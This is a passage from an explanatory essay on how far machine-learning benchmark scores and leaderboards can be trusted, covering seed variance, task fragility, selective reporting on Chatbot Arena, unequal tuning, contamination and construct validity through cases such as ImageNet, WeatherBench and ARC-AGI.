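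Training is partly random too. A neural network usually starts from random numbers set by a value called the seed, and changing the seed produces a somewhat different system. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 practices that can inflate a result without amounting to fraud, including trying many seeds and keeping the best. In one case, picking the best of 10,000 seeds gave a spurious gain of 1.82% on ImageNet. A finished language model's score can also vary from run to run, because the model picks its words partly at random. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, the highest and lowest of ten runs can differ by 10%. A bigger test set doesn't remove this variation, but repeating the run and reporting the spread shows how large it is.

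### Choice of tasks

Many benchmarks average scores over several tasks, and a system can come first on average because of a single task. Oh proposes three checks for this, all of which need only the score on each task. For each of the k tasks, subtract the runner-up's score from the winner's to get a difference, δ. Then calculate:

- effect size = (mean of δ) / (standard deviation of δ), which should be above 0.2
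- win rate = (number of tasks on which δ is positive) / k, which should be above 0.6
- breakdown point = (smallest number of tasks whose removal wipes out the lead) / k, which should be above 0.2

The breakdown point is easy to find by removing tasks one at a time, in order of the winner's advantage, largest first, until the lead is gone.

Here is an invented case with five tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
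|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 70 | 71 | 80 | 60 | 74.2 |
| System B | 72 | 72 | 73 | 81 | 62 | 72.0 |
| Difference (δ) | +18 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −2 | +2.2 |

System A leads by 2.2 points on average. The standard deviation of the differences is 8.8, so the effect size is 2.2/8.8, or 0.25, and A passes that test. But A wins only one task in five, so it clearly fails on win rate, at 0.2. Removing Task 1 puts B ahead by 72.0 to 70.25, so the breakdown point is also 0.2. Under Oh's formula, a breakdown point of exactly 0.2 fails, although the paper's appendix describes only values below 0.2 as failing. The formula is the better choice here because a lead on five tasks can't have a breakdown point below 0.2, so no such lead could fail under the appendix's wording.

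The effect size check is very weak. A value of 0.2 means the gap is one fifth as large as the variation between tasks, though Oh describes it as slightly exceeding that variation. If we treat the five tasks as a sample of the tasks that could have been chosen, System A's 2.2-point lead is only 0.56 standard errors.

A is much better at one task and slightly worse at four, which readers can't tell from the averages. The 18-point gain on Task 1 might still be the most interesting result in the table, and A is the better choice for anyone who needs Task 1 done.

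Oh applied the checks to ten public leaderboards, using results through the end of 2025. On each, Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models (14 for the forecasting leaderboards) and called a pair fragile if the model with the better average failed at least one check.

| Leaderboard | What the models do | Tasks | Fail effect size | Fail win rate | Fail breakdown point | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
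| HELM MMLU | Answer exam questions | 57 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 39% |
| Open VLM | Interpret images and text | 29 | 26% | 21% | 41% | 42% |
| LiveBench | Answer regularly updated questions | 21 | 22% | 39% | 36% | 44% |
| Open ASR | Recognise speech | 8 | 30% | 35% | 32% | 46% |
| VBench | Generate video | 16 | 22% | 34% | 47% | 54% |
| TabArena, regression | Predict quantities from tables | 13 | 3% | 47% | 55% | 58% |
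| TabArena, multiclass | Sort table rows into several classes | 8 | 44% | 42% | 52% | 59% |
| TabArena, binary | Sort table rows into two classes | 30 | 28% | 38% | 59% | 61% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | Forecast time series | 72 | 29% | 46% | 57% | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | Forecast time series | 72 | 55% | 60% | 75% | 75% |

Over all ten, about 52% of the 1,702 pairs were fragile. The last two rows cover the same models and data. Squaring the errors gives the worst forecasts more weight, so a single unusual dataset can decide the order. As a result, fragility rises by 13 points.

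The ten leaderboards cover only seven benchmarks, since TabArena appears three times and TSFM-Bench twice. A more serious limitation is that most of the pairs don't include the top model. Among 20 models, the top model is in only 19 of the 190 pairs, so the 52% is not the share of state-of-the-art claims that would fail. That share may be higher, because leads are more fragile near the top. On HELM MMLU, 53% of pairs among the top ten models were fragile, compared with 20% among the top 60.

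Oh answers several objections, including that the thresholds are too strict. Earlier researchers had proposed requiring a 75% chance of winning before calling one method better than another, so a 60% threshold is lenient by comparison. Lowering the required win rate to 50% hardly reduces fragility, which still ranges from 35% to 75%.

Another objection is that people choosing a model only want the one with the best average score. Oh accepts that an average helps them find a good model, but not that it shows the model is better in general. Someone who chooses a model as a chemistry tutor by its average score over 57 subjects may get one that is weak at chemistry.

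In Oh's checks on HELM MMLU, adding tasks did not make pairs less fragile. With seven of the subjects, 30% of pairs were fragile, and with all 57, 39% were. Oh attributes this to how varied the tasks are, but part of the explanation is that more tasks make the estimate of a win rate more precise without raising it. Extra tasks do help distinguish real differences from chance. A standard significance test found a clear difference in 75% of pairs on the 57-subject benchmark, but in only 7% to 9% of pairs on the two leaderboards with eight tasks.

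Some researchers reply that everybody already knows rankings are noisy. Oh agrees that the statistical advice is about twenty years old but says it hasn't changed what people write. Authors also say that reviewers expect winning scores. Oh answers that conferences would have to change their rules together.

### Selective reporting

All these calculations assume that the table contains every result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of missing results on Chatbot Arena, where a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength π and assumes that model i beats model j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j). On the site's scale, a model 100 points ahead of another wins about 64% of their contests.

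Singh and colleagues combined several sets of records covering two million contests, 243 models and 42 providers. Some records were public, and others came from Cohere, which employs many of the researchers and enters its own models. They disclose that they started the study after a Cohere model seemed to be getting too few contests. To find unannounced models, they collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and checked which models were taking part.

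*The Leaderboard Illusion* found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and ten from Google, but none from a university. Meta had another 16 on a separate vision leaderboard. Providers did not have to publish the scores of variants they decided not to release. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, in second place.

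Picking the best of 27 scores inflates the result even if all 27 variants are equally good. Suppose each score differs from the true strength only by an independent error that follows a bell curve. Each score then has a 2.5% chance of being more than 1.96 standard deviations too high. The chance that the best of the 27 is too high by that much is 1 − 0.975^27, or about 50%, and on average the best score is 2.0 standard deviations too high.

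How much picking the best variant inflates a score depends on how many votes each variant gets. On Arena's scale, the score of a model with v votes against close rivals has an error with a standard deviation of about 347/√v points. That's about 8 points after 2,000 votes, so the luckiest of 27 equally good variants would score about 16 points above its true level.

Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site, entering the same Cohere model twice without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. When they entered two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them, though some of that difference may have been real.

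LMArena's operators replied within weeks with *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* (2025), which disputes the size of the effect, among other things. Singh and colleagues had simulated testing ten variants and reported a gain of about 100 points, though elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena points out that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had chosen themselves. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives about 14 points for that case, so LMArena seems roughly right about how much luck alone can add.

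LMArena also says that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores didn't really differ. That's true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a provider with two equally good copies can still publish the luckier score. Where models' scores are close, a meaningless 17-point difference can move a model four places.

The two sides disagree about whether the testing was secret. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024, that any provider could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025. Both could be partly right if the rule was public but few people understood how much it allowed.

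The best argument in the reply is that private testing benefits everyone by helping developers find their best model. This holds as long as people can use the model that was tested and its score comes from new votes. The Llama 4 model that people could use was not the one tested. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the site's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that its entry was a customised model. On the votes, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, point out that the advantage from lucky private scores disappears if the public ranking ignores votes from private testing, but only fades if the site mixes those votes with new ones.

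LMArena has since moved its rules in this direction. It promised that if a provider had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it promised a public list of retired models from June 2025, after Singh and colleagues had counted 205 that the site had quietly stopped using. The site is now called Arena, and its rules, updated in April 2026, require a provider to confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release (Arena, 2026). If the two differ, the site removes the model until it can retest it. But the site still lets providers test several variants privately, and it hasn't adopted Singh and colleagues' main recommendation, to publish every score.

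Publishing every score would not be enough. Hays and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a provider with a competitive model gains by entering another copy of it, even when every entry is public and voters behave exactly as the scoring method assumes. If ten providers enter one equally good model each, each has a 10% chance of coming first, but a provider that enters five copies raises its chance to 5 in 14, or 36%. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, a single extra copy raised some models by seven places or more. Adding copies of other models can also raise an entry's rank. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes adding ten copies of whichever model was most favourable to a given entry. This usually moved the entry up one to seven places, but one model went from 19th to fourth.

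Hays and colleagues suggest making each provider rank its own models in advance. The site would then lower a model's score whenever a model that its provider had ranked higher did worse. A provider that submitted two identical copies would have to rank one above the other before the votes came in, so the second copy would give it no extra chance at a lucky high score. However, a provider may have reason to rank its models dishonestly. If it mainly wants to win among models with public weights, for instance, it may rank its open model above a better closed one so that an unlucky score for the closed model can't lower the open model's score. Hays and colleagues also offer a version that ignores the provider's ranking once there are enough votes to separate the models.

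### Unequal effort

In an ordinary research paper, the authors run both their own system and the baselines, so they decide how hard to work on each. Leech and colleagues distinguish between choosing a weak baseline and choosing a strong one but tuning it badly. The second can easily happen by accident, since people spend more time on their own idea. They cite a finding that 79% of papers claiming that machine learning beats conventional methods for solving a type of physics equation used a weak baseline. Companies also make uneven comparisons. When Google launched Gemini, it compared the model's score on school mathematics with GPT-4 Turbo's. Gemini's score came from answering each question 32 times and taking the most common answer, while GPT-4 Turbo's was obtained without such voting.

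Liao and colleagues collected cases in which researchers properly tuned an older method. In recommender systems, a standard older technique beat all the newer methods once it was well tuned. In one area of text search, a method from 2004 was better than every neural network developed up to 2019. In image recognition, a set of small training tricks added four percentage points to an existing network's ImageNet accuracy in 2018, which put it ahead of newer designs meant to improve on it.

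Differences in tuning budgets can account for almost all of a lead. In metric learning, where a program learns to judge how similar two things are, researchers reran several methods with the same underlying network and the same computing budget for tuning. The differences between the best methods nearly vanished. Most of the reported progress had come from better underlying networks and more tuning. The researchers had measured the confounding that critics of leaderboards describe.

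These cases show that unequal effort has misled whole subfields for years, which is reason enough to ask about it, but they don't show how common the problem is. Liao and colleagues reviewed papers that examine evaluation, which people mostly publish when they find something wrong. Leech and colleagues say they don't estimate how often their 44 practices occur.

With language models, much of the unequal effort goes into preparing for the test. Older benchmarks usually came with a fixed training set, but most current ones supply only test questions, and developers train on whatever they like. They can legitimately practise on similar questions without seeing the real ones. To measure how much this can help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Chatbot Arena data, then had GPT-4o judge their answers to 500 difficult prompts from the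 site. Against the same rival, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. They scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on the exam questions of MMLU, so the practice did not improve anything else the researchers reported measuring.

LMArena objects that this result came from a fixed set of prompts and a machine judge, not real voting. Singh and colleagues had noted that scores on those prompts correlate at 98.6% with the site's rankings, but a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for models trained to do well on that kind of prompt. The improvement on the prompts themselves is still large.

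Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, use game theory to ask whether this kind of competition would ever stabilize. In their game, each developer has a model of some true quality and can raise its score on one benchmark through extra training. A developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of that training. They look for a Nash equilibrium, where no developer could do better by changing only its own amount of extra training.

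They first prove that any equilibrium must rank the models by true quality, because they assume that a better model needs less extra training to reach any given score and that its advantage doesn't shrink as the target score rises. In equilibrium, the developer in last place gains nothing from training for the test, so it does none. The developer just above then keeps its rank without training, so it does none either, and the same reasoning applies to each developer up the table. So in the only possible equilibrium, nobody trains for the test.

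This can last only if, for each pair of neighbours in the ranking, overtaking costs at least as much as the extra reward for the higher place. Suppose that first place is worth 10, second place is worth 4, and the runner-up can overtake by spending 2. It will, since 10 − 2 is more than 4. The former leader then trains enough to make another attempt unprofitable, so the runner-up stops spending. The leader sees that it can stop too, and the cycle repeats.

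Chen and colleagues prove that current benchmarks have no equilibrium if some place in the ranking is worth more than the effort needed to take it. Their abstract leaves out this condition, and they don't measure what places are worth, though first place on a famous leaderboard is plausibly worth a good deal of training. They also consider only equilibria in which each developer settles on one fixed amount of effort.

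They study a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the organisers give every model the same extra training on the kind of task the benchmark tests before scoring it. Training has diminishing returns, so once all the models have had a lot of it, a little more makes hardly any difference and overtaking another model takes much more training. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with five sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 on Winogrande, a test of whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. With no shared training, 18 additional training steps for one model were enough to change the ranking, but after 3,000 shared steps it would take 384,668.

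The second number calls for some caution because it comes from extending a fitted curve to more than a hundred times the length of the experiment's training runs. All five models also belong to one family, and the researchers used size as a stand-in for true quality. The general upward trend is believable, but the exact figure isn't very reliable.

Tune-before-test also has drawbacks. The organisers have to pay for the training, and companies that keep their models private would have to let the organisers train them. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that it blurs the difference between what a model can already do and how well it adapts to a new task. A buyer who plans to use a model as it comes may care only about what it can already do.

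### Contamination

Contamination, unlike practice on similar questions, occurs when the test questions themselves, or close copies, end up in the training data. This often happens unintentionally, because language models are trained on huge collections of web pages and published test questions are on the web. It can also happen indirectly, when a model is trained on text written by another model that was trained on the test questions. Developers can remove exact copies with a simple search, but that misses reworded questions.

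Leech and colleagues report that Gemini 1.0 Ultra's score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 74.4% to 89.0% after a single exposure to the test. That gain of nearly 15 points is far larger than the gaps between leading models on most leaderboards.

Contamination doesn't necessarily change who is ahead, though. Liao and colleagues describe CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images in which 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training data. Removing the duplicates lowered some models' performance by as much as a relative 14%. But everyone who used the standard training set had trained on the same duplicates, so no team had an obvious advantage. Language model developers, by contrast, each collect their own training data, so one model may have been trained on test questions that its rival wasn't. Most of the leading companies don't disclose their training data, so outsiders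 usually can't tell whether this has happened.

Reusing the same test for years seems less dangerous than one might expect. In principle, researchers who keep choosing whatever scores best on a test will gradually fit their methods to its particular questions. Liao and colleagues report that studies of several popular benchmarks, mostly classification benchmarks, found little or no sign of this even after a decade.

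The best check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and test all the models again. If every model's score drops, the new questions may just be harder. If one model's score drops much further than the others, that model was probably trained on the old questions. LiveBench does something similar by replacing about a sixth of its questions every month.

### A checklist for a results table

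A reviewer can usually answer the third question below from the table itself. The others may mean asking the authors.

1. How many test questions are there, and on what share of them is exactly one of the top two systems right? The lead should be at least 2√(q/n).
2. How much do the scores change when the authors repeat the training or the test? Ask for the average and the spread over several runs.
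3. On how many tasks does the winner actually win, and who leads if its best task is left out?
4. How many versions did the team try, and did the final score come from data that played no part in choosing between them?
5. Is the strongest existing system in the table, and did the authors spend as much time and computing power tuning it as they spent on their own?
6. Did every system get the same number of attempts at each question and the same scoring program?
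7. Could any of the systems have trained on the test questions, and does the lead survive on questions written after the training ended?

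## Deciding what a benchmark score allows one to conclude

Suppose System B's lead over System A in the invented speech test passes every check on that list. The lead is too large to be luck, both teams worked equally hard, and neither system had been exposed to the test sentences. Readers could still draw conclusions ranging from very modest to very ambitious.

| Claim | Example | What else must be true |
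|---|---|---|
| It scored higher here | System B made fewer errors on these 500 sentences | The organisers scored both systems correctly and in the same way |
| It would score higher on new data of the same kind | B would also win on another 500 sentences recorded in the same way | The test sentences are a fair and large enough sample, and played no part in building either system |
| It has the named ability | B is better at recognising speech | The task, data and metric represent speech recognition well, and B also leads on other reasonable tests of it |
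| Its design explains the success | B leads because of its new way of modelling pronunciation | Nothing else that differs between the systems could have produced the lead |
| It will be useful in practice | A hospital should use B to write up doctors' notes | The hospital's recordings resemble the test's, and the metric penalises errors roughly in line with what they cost the hospital |

The claims get more ambitious further down, but evidence can support one without supporting the others. A hospital could try System B on its own recordings and find it useful without knowing why it works. BBN's pronunciation experiment explained one part of its system without showing how well the system recognised speech in general.

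The claim about ability raises a problem familiar from intelligence tests. Nobody can observe intelligence directly, so psychologists have to argue that a test measures it. They say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure.

### Scores plus assumptions

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply the psychologists' work to machine learning. Their central idea fits on one line:

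M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the assumptions, and I for the inference, or conclusion. If the scores are correct and the assumptions hold, the conclusion follows. If an assumption is false, the scores no longer support the conclusion, though it may still be true. If the conclusion is false even though the scores are correct, at least one assumption must be wrong, as may be the case when a winning system disappoints its users.

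Some theorists treat validity as a property of the test itself, which is valid if the ability causes the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka follow a different tradition, in which validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores. On this view it makes little sense to ask whether ImageNet is valid without saying what somebody wants to conclude from it. They take a four-step procedure from educational testing:

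1. State the intended conclusion precisely.
2. List the conditions that would make it follow from the scores.
3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

The simplest case is the step from the test set to new data of the same kind. Let f be a model, xᵢ one of n test examples, yᵢ its correct answer and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer. The benchmark gives the empirical error, which is the average penalty on the test set:

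R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Researchers usually want to know the expected error, R(f), which is the average penalty over an endless supply of new examples from the same source. A benchmark score estimates this error well under three conditions, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call internal validity. The test data must be independent of the models, the examples must be independent draws from a single source, and there must be enough of them.

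They add that these conditions are enough for a reader to infer that certain algorithms or designs lead to lower error on the task. This seems too generous, because none of the three conditions requires the systems to differ in only one respect, and comparisons without that control misled researchers in metric learning. The position paper *Benchmark Method-Comparisons Are Posterior Identifiability Problems* describes the difficulty more accurately. It treats the gap between two systems as the combined result of several effects, including the algorithm, how well it happens to suit the workload and how well it runs on the hardware. Measuring how much each effect contributes takes further experiments that vary the causes separately.

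Freiesleben and Zezulka name four other kinds of validity, and three cases show what each one involves.

### ImageNet and the ability to classify images

The best error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Concluding that computers had become that good at classifying images in general requires internal, external and content validity. External validity means that the results hold up on other relevant tests and metrics. Content validity means that the task, data and metric represent the ability to classify images.

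Researchers had reused the same ImageNet data for years, so their models weren't strictly independent of it. Another team built a new test set by following the original recipe, and the models did about 11–14% worse on it. The models kept the same ranking, though, and newer ones lost less than older ones. If researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old test set, the newer models should have lost at least as much. The team therefore attributed the drop to subtle differences in how it had collected the new images.

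That explanation is reassuring about cheating but rather worrying in other respects. If scores fall by more than ten points on a second set of photographs collected the same way, an error rate of 3.57% describes only the set it was measured on. Scores also drop sharply when the images are slightly corrupted.

Model rankings carry over to new datasets much better than scores do. When researchers trained six influential algorithms on ImageNot, a replacement for ImageNet, each brought a gain similar to the one it had brought on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka also cite a study of 16 ImageNet models on other classification tasks. The correlation they give for it is 0.55, rising to 0.86 on large datasets, which is good but well short of perfect, although they describe the rankings as almost perfectly preserved.

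Of the test's 1,000 classes, 120 are breeds of dog, which the organisers included to make the task harder. Each image has just one official label, although about 20% of the images could reasonably have several, so the organisers let a system make five guesses and counted it right if any of them matched. For a photo labelled "miniature schnauzer", a system is right if it guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan, but wrong if it guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, even if the photo shows a dog sitting in a street.

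Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet error rates provide little information about image classification in general, but that a model that does better on ImageNet will tend to do better on other image classification tasks. This is enough for a funder who wants to know whether the field is making progress, but not for someone who needs to know how often a system will be wrong.

### WeatherBench and the choice of a forecast

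WeatherBench compares weather forecasting systems on decades of global records. GraphCast, a neural network, was the first machine learning system to beat HRES, a leading physics-based system already in use, on several of WeatherBench's main measures. An energy company might want to conclude that it should switch to GraphCast.

The benchmark is well designed. Meteorologists chose its tasks and metrics using established theory, and its default test data come from the most recent year, so teams can't fit their systems to the same data indefinitely. The energy company also needs consequential validity, which means that the metric has to reflect what errors cost the company and the test has to resemble the conditions in which the company will use the forecasts.

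The standard measures of forecast accuracy can reward vagueness. Suppose a storm will drop 10 millimetres of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast of 10 millimetres in one town and none in the other is exactly right half the time. Otherwise it is 10 millimetres out in both towns, for a total squared error of 200, so its average is 100. A forecast of 5 millimetres in each town always has a total squared error of 50. It therefore scores better, although it never predicts the storm. GraphCast tends to produce blurry forecasts at longer range, and the usual metrics penalise missed storms too lightly.

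GraphCast also gives a single prediction without the uncertainty estimate that energy planners depend on. The benchmark uses input data cleaned up with the help of physical models, and forecasters working in real time don't always have such data.

Most of this can be fixed. WeatherBench lets users define their own metrics, so an energy company could penalise forecasts of too much sunshine more heavily than forecasts of too little. Another neural network, GenCast, does estimate uncertainty. Until a company has done this sort of work, though, it can use the leaderboard to pick systems to try but not to decide which one to buy.

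### The Fragile Families Challenge and the meaning of failure

In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, sociologists invited teams to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds, including their school grades, whether a parent had been laid off and whether the household had suffered material hardship. The teams used surveys that had followed more than 4,200 American families since the children were born. The organisers received 160 submissions. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone, the best scores were 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs.

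After every model failed to predict life outcomes, some researchers wondered whether those outcomes are unpredictable. To draw that conclusion about the world from the models' failure, researchers need what Freiesleben and Zezulka call auxiliary validity, which means they have to rule out other explanations, such as weak models, too little data or missing information.

The number and variety of submissions make weak models an unlikely explanation. Too few families is a more serious possibility, since the surveys recorded 12,942 facts about each family, roughly three times the number of families in the study. The small sample also made the winner uncertain. When researchers drew new test sets at random from the existing one, the top model for predicting grades changed more than half the time. The results therefore can't support a claim about which model was best, though this uncertainty hardly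 weakens the claim that they all did badly.

Another team interviewed 40 of the children and their families to look for missing information, mostly in cases where the grade predictions had been wrong. One girl had done better than predicted, apparently because she had a strong network of people outside her immediate family, which the surveys hadn't asked about. Other children had been affected by events that happened after the survey, so no questionnaire could have captured them.

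Some outcomes are easier to predict. A later study of people in their forties reached 0.53 for hourly wages on the same scale. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude only that predictions of individual life events are likely to be poor overall, especially for young and marginalised people, even if they often beat guessing. They also note that simple models with a few variables often did about as well as complicated ones, which is perhaps the most useful finding for anyone considering buying such a system.

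### Rankings and capability claims

Other benchmarks may share ImageNet's pattern of stable rankings and unstable scores. In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, an ICML workshop paper, Paul (2026) argues that a statement like "95% on Benchmark X" conflates a method ranking (one system scores above another on a given test) with a capability claim (a system has an ability that extends beyond the test). Paul argues that a ranking needs only reliability, meaning that repeated measurement gives much the same order, while a capability claim also needs validity.

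Paul predicts from this that a new version of a test should produce the same ranking if it keeps the structure of the questions, and much lower scores if it changes that structure.

The evidence for stable rankings comes from 264,761 paraphrased questions. Paul compared the rankings before and after paraphrasing using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of systems that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. Within each group of models, τ stayed above 0.9. Among 20 systems, which form 190 pairs, that would mean at most nine swaps. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that the rankings of 34 language models on six benchmarks were also fairly stable, but that scores fell significantly, which complicates Paul's theory. Rewording the questions can therefore be enough to make a percentage misleading.

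Paul's evidence for collapse is that scores fell on newer tests. They fell from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must play unfamiliar games without being told the rules or the goal. On SWE-bench, where models fix problems in real software, scores fell from 93.9% on the Verified version to 77.8% on the newer Pro version, and the ranking did not change.

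The fall in scores from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 is hard to interpret because the two tests set different tasks. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that models are bad at ARC-AGI-2. The fall counts against a claim that models had mastered "abstract reasoning", which should cover both tests, but not against a claim that they could solve visual puzzles.

The 0.37% is also out of date. By the summer of 2026 the record was 7.8%, and then Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, as The Decoder reported. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave that model's score as 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a different one. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the other preserves the model's reasoning between requests. By December a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100%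 with a harness that preserves reasoning, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

Some of the earlier failure had little to do with the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an existing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high when it could retain its reasoning and compress long histories. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra show an effect in the same direction. As with Fragile Families, a low score supports the conclusion that a model lacks an ability only if nothing in the set-up limited the model's performance.

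Interpreting a near-perfect score also requires assumptions. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and designed its tests to measure how far AI still falls short. A score of 99.9% leaves almost no shortfall that this test can detect. AI could still fall short on skills the games don't cover, so the conclusion depends on the test's content validity, meaning how much of "any skill" the games represent.

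Paul also reports that two models that both scored 100% differed about 40-fold in their sensitivity to paraphrasing. By contrast, *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) finds that models which do extremely well on a task also answer it more consistently than their high success rate alone would guarantee. Both findings could be right, because a 40-fold ratio can separate two small numbers. If one model changes its answer on 0.1% of reworded questions and another on 4%, both are fairly consistent, but a business that handles a thousand questions a day would notice the difference.

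### How far to trust a ranking

Relying on rankings rather than scores is sensible, but rankings also have limits. In *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models*, Salaudeen, Dorner and Hase (2025) had already distinguished comparing algorithms under controlled conditions from assessing a finished model's abilities. They say that a comparison of methods can survive distortions that affect every model alike. Contamination on a commercial leaderboard usually affects some models more than others. So Paul's claim that rankings need only reliability holds for the statement that A scored above B, but not for the statement that A's method is better.

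Rankings can also change between tests meant to measure the same ability. Psychologists expect such tests to agree, and call this convergent validity. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that finds questions relevant to a particular use across more than 20 collections of benchmarks. Models that ranked near the top on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism could rank near the bottom on questions that asked them to complete a passage about it. Some of this difference may be noise, since the second set of questions came from a benchmark that wasn't designed to test religious knowledge. The tool also found far fewer questions about programming in Go than in Python, so a high score for "programming" may largely reflect skill in Python.

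Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that researchers have to validate each pairing of a benchmark with a system. A set of school mathematics problems might measure reasoning in a model that has rarely seen such problems, but mostly measure the effects of practice in a model trained on thousands of them. If Schmon is right, evidence that a benchmark was valid for last year's models doesn't automatically apply to this year's.

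### The objection that every measurement needs assumptions

A defender of benchmarks could reply that no measurement would meet this standard. A doctor who reads 39°C and concludes that a patient has a fever also makes assumptions, such as that the thermometer works and was placed correctly. Nobody asks the doctor for a four-step validity argument, and critics can always find another assumption to question.

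Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt the view that validity is a matter of degree, that people's assessment of it changes as evidence comes in, and that a modest conclusion needs less support than an ambitious one. On this view, people can use a score without proving every assumption, but they have to state their assumptions so that others can check the doubtful ones, and claim no more than the evidence supports. A doctor can use a thermometer without arguing for its validity because other people made that argument long ago, with independent instruments and a good theory of heat. Meteorology gives WeatherBench something close to that support, but tests of "reasoning" or "moral judgement" have much less theory behind them.

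This is a good answer, but a worthless argument can still satisfy the scheme. Anyone can make the conclusion follow by assuming that any model that scores above 90% can reason. The assumptions have to be ones that somebody could check without relying on the score itself.

The scheme also has no rule for combining partial support. If a conclusion rests on three independent assumptions, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three hold is only 51%. A reader who finds each assumption fairly plausible can easily be too confident in the conclusion.

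Many papers skip even the easy checks. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Such estimates and tests help show whether a result would hold on new data of the same kind, a question that comes before any conclusion about abilities. They matter most when the leading systems' scores are close together, and another analysis cited in the paper found high or very high levels of such clustering on 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

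Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 and sorted their complaints into nine groups. Construct validity was among the recurring problems. One example is a test that treats English-language material as representative of culture as a whole. The review started from one well-known critique and followed the references to collect papers whose main purpose was to criticise benchmarks, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. It also cites a finding that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers originally came from other domains. Somebody who reuses a dataset in this way can't rely on its creators' reasons for thinking it measured the right thing, because they designed it to measure something else.

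## Weighing what a common, checkable test provides

People can accept nearly all of this criticism and still defend leaderboards. Every way of judging research has faults, and before benchmarks the field relied mostly on the opinions of senior people. Defenders argue that shared tests do several useful things that expert opinion does badly or not at all.

### What strangers can do with a shared test

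The simplest benefit of a common test is that other researchers can check a claim. Highleyman and Kamentsky could try Bledsoe and Browning's method on their own punch cards without anyone's permission, and their standing did not affect the result.

David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, calls the modern version of this "frictionless reproducibility". Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, summarise it as a combination of shared data, shared code and competitive challenges. Other researchers can test a rival method on the same data, or rerun the original code and change one part of it, instead of rebuilding the method from a description that may leave out something important. The challenge supplies an agreed score for judging whether the changed version did better. Each team can then start from the best existing program, so progress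 accumulates. Lotfi and colleagues are critics of benchmarking, but they call this benefit real and valuable.

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers behind tune-before-test, describes how this worked in practice. Researchers tried new network designs on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, then moved the promising designs up to ImageNet. More than 15,000 published papers report results on CIFAR-10.

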